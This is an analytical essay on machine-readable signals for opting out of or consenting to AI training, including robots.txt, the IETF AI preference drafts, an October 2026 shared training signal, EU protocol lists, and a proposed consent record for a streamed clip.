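The girl's mother can't write to developers she has never heard of, but their crawlers may read the shop's robots.txt file. Publishers, technology companies and standards bodies have proposed many alternatives to robots.txt. Most would make it easier for website owners to refuse training, but hardly any would let the mother consent or refuse on her daughter's behalf.

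### Signals in use or proposed

Ordinary robots.txt rules address crawlers by name. A site that wants to refuse training by OpenAI writes a rule for GPTBot, then another for Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and so on. Site operators have to keep adding names, and these rules don't stop crawlers the operators have never heard of. The rules can also name Google-Extended, which isn't a crawler. Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026) describes it as a label that lets a site refuse to have the pages Google collects used for training Gemini models or for *grounding*, which means looking up pages while a chatbot answers a question and basing the answer on them.

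Cloudflare's Content Signals, launched in September 2025, let a site set rules by use instead of by crawler. A site can add a line such as "search=yes, ai-train=no" to its robots.txt file, and a third category, "ai-input", covers grounding. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* points out that this is one company's extension of robots.txt.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common version since early 2025. Its AI Preferences group adopted two drafts. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) defines the uses a site can allow or refuse. *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) explains where a site can state those choices, either in a "Content-Usage" line in robots.txt or in the header that a server sends with each page.

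The group had hoped to finish in August 2025 but couldn't agree on the vocabulary. Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF who now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes the dispute in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). By November 2026 members had nearly settled what counts as training and, after a more heated argument, had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. They were still arguing about everything else an AI product might do with a page, including grounding. The attachment draft had lapsed by August, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026). IETF drafts expire after six months unless renewed, but the group can still revive this one.

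French publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) through a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body. A publisher sets a value of 1 to reserve its rights against text and data mining, and can link to a policy that gives a contact for licences. With Really Simple Licensing, whose first full version appeared in December 2025, a publisher adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file containing its terms. These may require credit, or payment each time a crawler fetches a page or a chatbot uses it.

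Creative Commons proposed its CC signals in 2025 for people willing to share their work on certain conditions. These people could ask developers for credit, for a contribution to them or the wider commons, or for openness in return. In October 2026, Creative Commons also asked the European Commission for an agreed opt-out standard and an EU registry where rightholders would list works they don't want mined (*Key Issues*, 2026).

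Some signals are stored in the file itself. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, includes a data mining field in its format for photo metadata, the information stored with a picture. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has designed a similar statement that its maker can sign digitally. Boniface de Champris objects in *Copyright & AI* (2026), published by a technology industry group, that people can alter such metadata, that websites routinely strip it, and that it can't reliably show who owns a work. He is right about all three, although robots.txt can't reliably show ownership either.

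### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a single robots.txt instruction about AI training. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, told an IETF mailing list the same day that his company had started building support for it. He had written the specification, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026) reproduces his example:

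```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line of a robots.txt group normally names a crawler, but here it names a use. The second line disallows training on the whole site, and the third exempts the press kit, which works because a longer path overrides a shorter one. Kelley added no new commands. Software that doesn't recognise the name skips the group, as it would skip instructions for an unfamiliar crawler.

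Training here means using an item to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. It doesn't include ranking a page in search results or grounding. Kessler's *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (2026) points out that a rule for all crawlers doesn't count as a rule for the new name used to state a preference about training. A site that has barred every crawler for ten years has therefore stated no such preference. The Czech shops whose files Shoptet changed in late summer haven't stated one either, because the new name hadn't been published yet. Their refusals still count with any developer that reads the older format.

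The signal also covers only what the developer does with a page after a crawler fetches it. A site that wants to keep crawlers out still has to bar them by name or block them.

A site's operator sets its consent signal. Twitch could in theory add a line to its robots.txt file for each streamer who refuses training, but the standard doesn't require crawlers to read past the first 500 kibibytes. At about 25 characters a line, that leaves room for about 20,000 channels, far fewer than Twitch has. A large platform would need to mark individual pages instead.

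The four companies have different timetables and will apply the signal differently:

| Company | When it will honour the signal | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | A tag on a single page can override robots.txt |
| Google | Aims for early 2027 | The signal also refuses grounding in Gemini, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing rules for its crawlers continue to apply |
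| Anthropic | No date, but work has started | Nothing announced |

Google will treat a refusal as a refusal of Google-Extended too. In Schwartz's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (2026), Google's John Mueller presents this as a way for sites to make one broad choice and then adjust it for individual companies. The adjustment doesn't help a newspaper that wants Gemini to cite its articles but not train on them, because allowing Google-Extended allows both. Sasson's *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026) found no way in Google's documentation to refuse only training.

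According to Schwartz's *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (2026), a publisher can refuse training and still let Microsoft's Copilot cite its articles. The publisher can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses.

Microsoft will stop treating its older "NoArchive" and "NoCache" tags as AI refusals on 1 March 2027. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use them can record a grounding preference that expires in September 2027. Sasson warns that once Microsoft finds either new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page. A publisher that converts its pages gradually could lose protection for the ones it hasn't reached.

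OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the signal covers "foundational generative AI training". That may be narrower than Kelley's definition, which would also include later adjustments to a finished model. OpenAI has not explained which instruction takes precedence if a site refuses training through the shared signal but allows GPTBot. Meta has not committed to the signal.

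### Cooper's criticism

Cooper stresses that Kelley's specification has no official status. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and people submit more than 1,000 individual drafts a year. The AI Preferences group had not discussed Kelley's draft before the companies announced their support. But if the four largest search and AI providers read the signal and site operators adopt it, it may become the standard in practice whatever the group decides.

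Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called this "the antithesis" of how standards bodies work, according to Abu-Fadel's *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (2026). His complaint is fair, though publishers had by then waited nearly two years for the group to produce something usable. The danger is that the companies have settled the parts they like and now have less reason to compromise on the rest.

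Cooper also criticises what the group left out. It had mostly agreed on a definition of search, and Google and Microsoft between them run nearly all web search. The group could have let a site state plainly that it allows search and refuses training. It also left out AI answers, which matter more and more to publishers. Guaglione (2026) reported in November, in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, that Yahoo had taken a licence from a new collective that pays publishers for content used in AI search. A publisher gains little from refusing training if its main worry is that readers get its news from a chatbot.

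Cooper still sees value in the signal for operators who are tired of updating long lists of crawlers. But Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with online publishers, calls it "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised not to buy material from other scrapers or take it from Common Crawl. That gap could matter a great deal, since a developer that never visits a site has no reason to read its robots.txt file.

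### The Commission's missing list

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect rights reservations made under the copyright directive. Many of the largest developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to follow robots.txt and other suitable protocols. The European Commission held a public consultation from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 on which other protocols are suitable, and planned to publish a list of generally agreed ones, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*.

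The Commission held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and published a summary soon afterwards, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). De Champris reports that participants disagreed so widely that the Commission postponed the second workshop. He also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations, and thinks none of the seven candidates is fit for use. His group is one of those associations, so he has an interest in the outcome. The Commission had not published the list by September, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

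Authors must therefore guess which format will count. Kelley's signal ought to meet the Hamburg appeal court's requirement for a machine-readable reservation once developers read it. But careful publishers will probably keep using several formats at once, which creates new opportunities for contradictions between them.

### Who is speaking, and for whom

A developer can learn from any of these signals that somebody said yes or no, but the signals leave out most of what it would need to know to treat a yes as valid consent.

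Current signals most basically lack the identity of whoever is expressing the preference. The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a developer may be unable to tell where a preference came from, and that a preference in robots.txt implies only that the server is its source. A better signal would state the speaker's role, such as host, author, publisher, person depicted or parent, and the basis for any claim to speak for someone else. A picture agency might cite its contract with a photographer, and a platform might cite the clause in its terms that lets it license users' videos for training.

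A refusal needs less proof than a permission, because a stranger who falsely refuses training on a photograph deprives the developer of only one picture, while one who falsely permits it may lead the developer to wrong the photographer and everyone in the picture. The "Allow" line in Kelley's example therefore deserves more caution than the "Disallow" line. It does no harm when a company writes it for its own press kit, but if a platform wrote the same line for its users' pages, it would cover only the platform's own interests unless the users had authorized it.

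The signal should also list the people who haven't answered. The photographer's consent looks complete when the record mentions only copyright. If the record also says "two people shown, neither asked", a developer knows that it needs another legal basis for using their images or must blur them. This would also resolve many apparent conflicts, because a host and a photographer answer for different claims.

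### Which item and which use

A robots.txt file covers an address, but people copy pictures from one address to another. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains how this makes refusals ineffective. If a blog links to a picture on an artist's website, a crawler that finds the link on the blog never reads the artist's robots.txt file. Checking that file for each of a billion links would take a lot of time and computing. Spawning, which builds opt-out tools, therefore wants to attach refusals to the address of each picture.

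That helps until someone saves the picture and uploads it elsewhere. A *content fingerprint* can help identify the copy. Software calculates a short code from the picture itself, so a resized or renamed copy gets the same code or a very similar one. The developer calculates a code for each picture it downloads and looks for a match in a registry. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a study for the Commission found that such technology could make opt-outs work even after people share or reformat a file.

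Heavily cropping an image may change its fingerprint, though, and two tourists' photographs of the Eiffel Tower may have similar fingerprints. Fingerprints are nearly useless for short chat messages, because thousands of people type the same words. The best identifier for those messages is probably the platform's message number, which is lost once someone copies the text.

A consent signal should specify the use as carefully as the item. A streamer might agree to help Twitch improve its captions but refuse to help Amazon build a video generator, yet under Kelley's signal both could count as training if the caption model generates text. Finer categories would fit people's wishes better, but they are harder to standardise, as two years of argument at the IETF have shown. A workable compromise would be a few standard uses that every crawler can process, with an optional note naming a particular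 product or developer. A developer that couldn't interpret the note would have to assume the permission didn't cover it.

### Choices, defaults and silence

Platforms know whether a user changed a setting, so they could easily add a field to their signals recording whether the user chose the answer, saw the default and left it, or never saw it. Shoptet could report this for every shop. Researchers would no longer have to compare thousands of files with templates to guess who wrote a refusal.

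Developers might ignore every refusal marked as a default, even when the merchant saw the setting and approved of it. The field should therefore come with a rule that a default refusal stands until the user changes it, while a default permission counts as no answer. The rule treats the two differently because a mistaken permission is harder to undo than a mistaken refusal.

A consent signal also needs a separate value for silence. Under the terms of Kelley's draft, a site that gives no instruction has expressed no preference, although Springer reads the draft as permitting training unless a publisher refuses. The signal should leave the consequences of silence to the law, which differs between copyright and privacy.

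Critics of opt-outs have some reason to doubt that silence means consent. When the music library AudioSparx let its members refuse a training deal with Stability AI, only 10 percent did, according to *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*. In polls, 93 percent of musicians in Australia and New Zealand wanted developers to pay for training. These figures make it hard to assume that every AudioSparx member who did nothing was willing to take part. They don't show that the other 90 percent misunderstood the choice, since someone may want payment and still accept a deal.

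Conflicts remain when the same person gives two answers, as when a site owner refuses training in general but allows GPTBot. Under the IETF's vocabulary, the refusal prevails. That is a sensible default when both statements come from one person, though the owner may have meant the permission for GPTBot as an exception, as Google assumes with Google-Extended. When different people disagree, the same default would let the host veto training on pictures that everyone else wants to share.

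### Dates and records

Robert Kneschke lost his case partly because he couldn't show that software in 2021 could have read his agency's ban. A dated, archived signal would spare others at least part of that argument. The signal should also give an end date, if there is one, and an address for withdrawing consent. Since withdrawal seldom affects a model that has already been trained, the signal should state what the developer promised to do in response: stop collecting, leave the item out of the next model, or retrain.

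The developer must also keep a record of which signal it read, when, and what it did with the item. Without that record, nobody can distinguish a developer that respected a refusal from one that never checked for it. Abu-Fadel reports figures that illustrate the problem, from ScalePost, a company that monitors crawlers. Over 30 days, the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' properties, and only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. A crawler can read that file once and apply it to thousands of pages, so the low percentage is weak evidence of whether the crawlers obeyed it.

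### How the existing signals score

The table rates the design of each signal, regardless of how many developers read that signal. "Partly" under dates usually means that the speaker can change the answer for future crawls, but the format doesn't record an end date or earlier answers.

| Signal | Speaker and authority | Item, wherever copied | Use | Chosen or default | Unanswered claims | Dates and withdrawal | Conflicts and silence | Audit record |
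|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for named crawlers | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Shared signal of October 2026 | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Content Signals | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| IETF drafts | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| TDMRep | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
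| Really Simple Licensing | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| CC signals | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| IPTC photo metadata | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| CAWG signed metadata | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

None of these formats records whether a person chose the answer. Only the IPTC format has a place for information about the people depicted, where photographers can note whether the models in a picture signed releases. That field predates the current debate about AI and doesn't specify whether a release covers training, but it shows that a picture file can carry such information. CAWG's signature can show who made a statement, but a person can still sign a false claim to own a picture.

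A registry could score well in every column or badly in most, depending on whether it checks identities, uses content fingerprints and lets the people depicted record their wishes. Creative Commons wants a registry for copyright opt-outs, so presumably a bystander could not use it.

### A record for one clip

Suppose a streamer walks through a street market while broadcasting. A viewer types a message about a friend's illness, and a stranger passes the camera, talking on the phone. The platform saves 30 seconds of this as a clip. A developer wants to use it to improve automatic captions and perhaps, later, to train a video generator. A full record might look like this:

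| Part of the clip | Who has a claim | Answer | How the person answered | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery from the platform's servers | Host | Yes, through its data feed | Contract with the developer | The contract ends |
| Video and commentary | Streamer, as author and subject | Captions yes, video generator no | Chose both on 2 November 2026, after a notice | 2 November 2027, or earlier withdrawal |
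| Chat message | Viewer, as author | None | Not asked; the channel's setting allows training | No date |
| Chat message | Person described | None | Not asked; no known contact | No date |
| Face and voice, seconds 12 to 19 | Passer-by | None | Not asked; not identified | No date |

The record would also contain a fingerprint of the clip, the date of the last change, an address for objections, and the developer's own entry: "Read on 20 November 2026. Used for captions, excluding the chat and seconds 12 to 19. Promised to leave the clip out of future models if the streamer withdraws consent."

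The developer can use 23 of the 30 seconds for captions because everyone with a claim to those seconds has given permission. It can't rely on consent for the other seven. It might still have a legal basis for using the passer-by's voice, such as legitimate interests, but it would have to argue for that openly instead of counting the streamer's consent as hers. The record includes the channel's setting, but not as the viewer's answer.

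### What such records would cost

The record leaves the passer-by anonymous, as it should. To register her own refusal for every clip she might appear in, she would have to give someone a picture of her face, and the girl's mother would have to do the same with her daughter's. Software would then have to compare those pictures with the face of every person in every clip. That would require something close to Clearview's database, which is a much greater intrusion than the one it would protect people from.

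A developer can avoid most of this by blurring every face for which there is no permission, which requires software to detect faces but not identify them. The software will miss some, as it did in CommonPool. People who find a particular clip can object to it without registering themselves.

Even an anonymous record can reveal too much. If it labels a message as describing a third party's health, anyone searching for gossip can filter for that label. The public part of the record should show only that someone else has an unanswered claim, and the platform should keep the details. Pseudonymous authors need similar protection. A woman who writes about her miscarriage under an invented name shouldn't have to prove her real name to a registry before it accepts her refusal.

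Registries also favour people with staff. A publisher can submit its catalogue in an afternoon, but a photographer with 40,000 pictures who spent 30 seconds on each would need 333 hours. Bulk tools would help, but only if she knew the registry existed. International copyright treaties have long barred countries from making foreign authors register to get copyright, partly for this reason. A registry should therefore be one of several ways to refuse, and a developer shouldn't treat a missing entry as permission.

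No developer could keep a full record for every item in a crawl of billions, and not every developer needs one. A developer that relies on a copyright exception mainly has to find and obey refusals, which a single line in a file can express. It needs the full record when it claims that people agreed. Platforms like Twitch are in the best position to keep one, because they already know who posted each item and what settings that person saw.

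### Making a signal count

A signal binds only a developer that has a duty to obey it. The companies backing the shared signal made a voluntary promise, which they can presumably withdraw or interpret narrowly. The law makes an EU rightholder's valid reservation binding even on a developer that never promised anything. If a subject's refusal has any force, it comes from data protection law.

In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board again advised AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping (Rijo, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, 2026). In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Sally-Anne Hinfey, a lawyer at the scraping company Zyte, asks how far a file built for robots can reflect a person's wishes. Zyte would lose business under the guidelines, but her question is a good one. Skipping a blocked page is a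 reasonable precaution when nobody has asked the people on it, as long as no one treats the host's refusal as a refusal by those people.

Enforcement would require someone to look inside training sets. An auditor could draw 1,000 items at random, ask the developer for its record of each, and compare the records with archived copies of the signals. If none of the 1,000 had been used despite a refusal, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of violations was below about 0.3 percent. In a collection of a billion items, that would still allow for nearly three million violations. The auditor could sample more heavily where mistakes are likely, for example among pictures of children or material bought from other scrapers. The auditor could also publish test pages that refuse training and contain invented sentences, then search the developer's data for those sentences.
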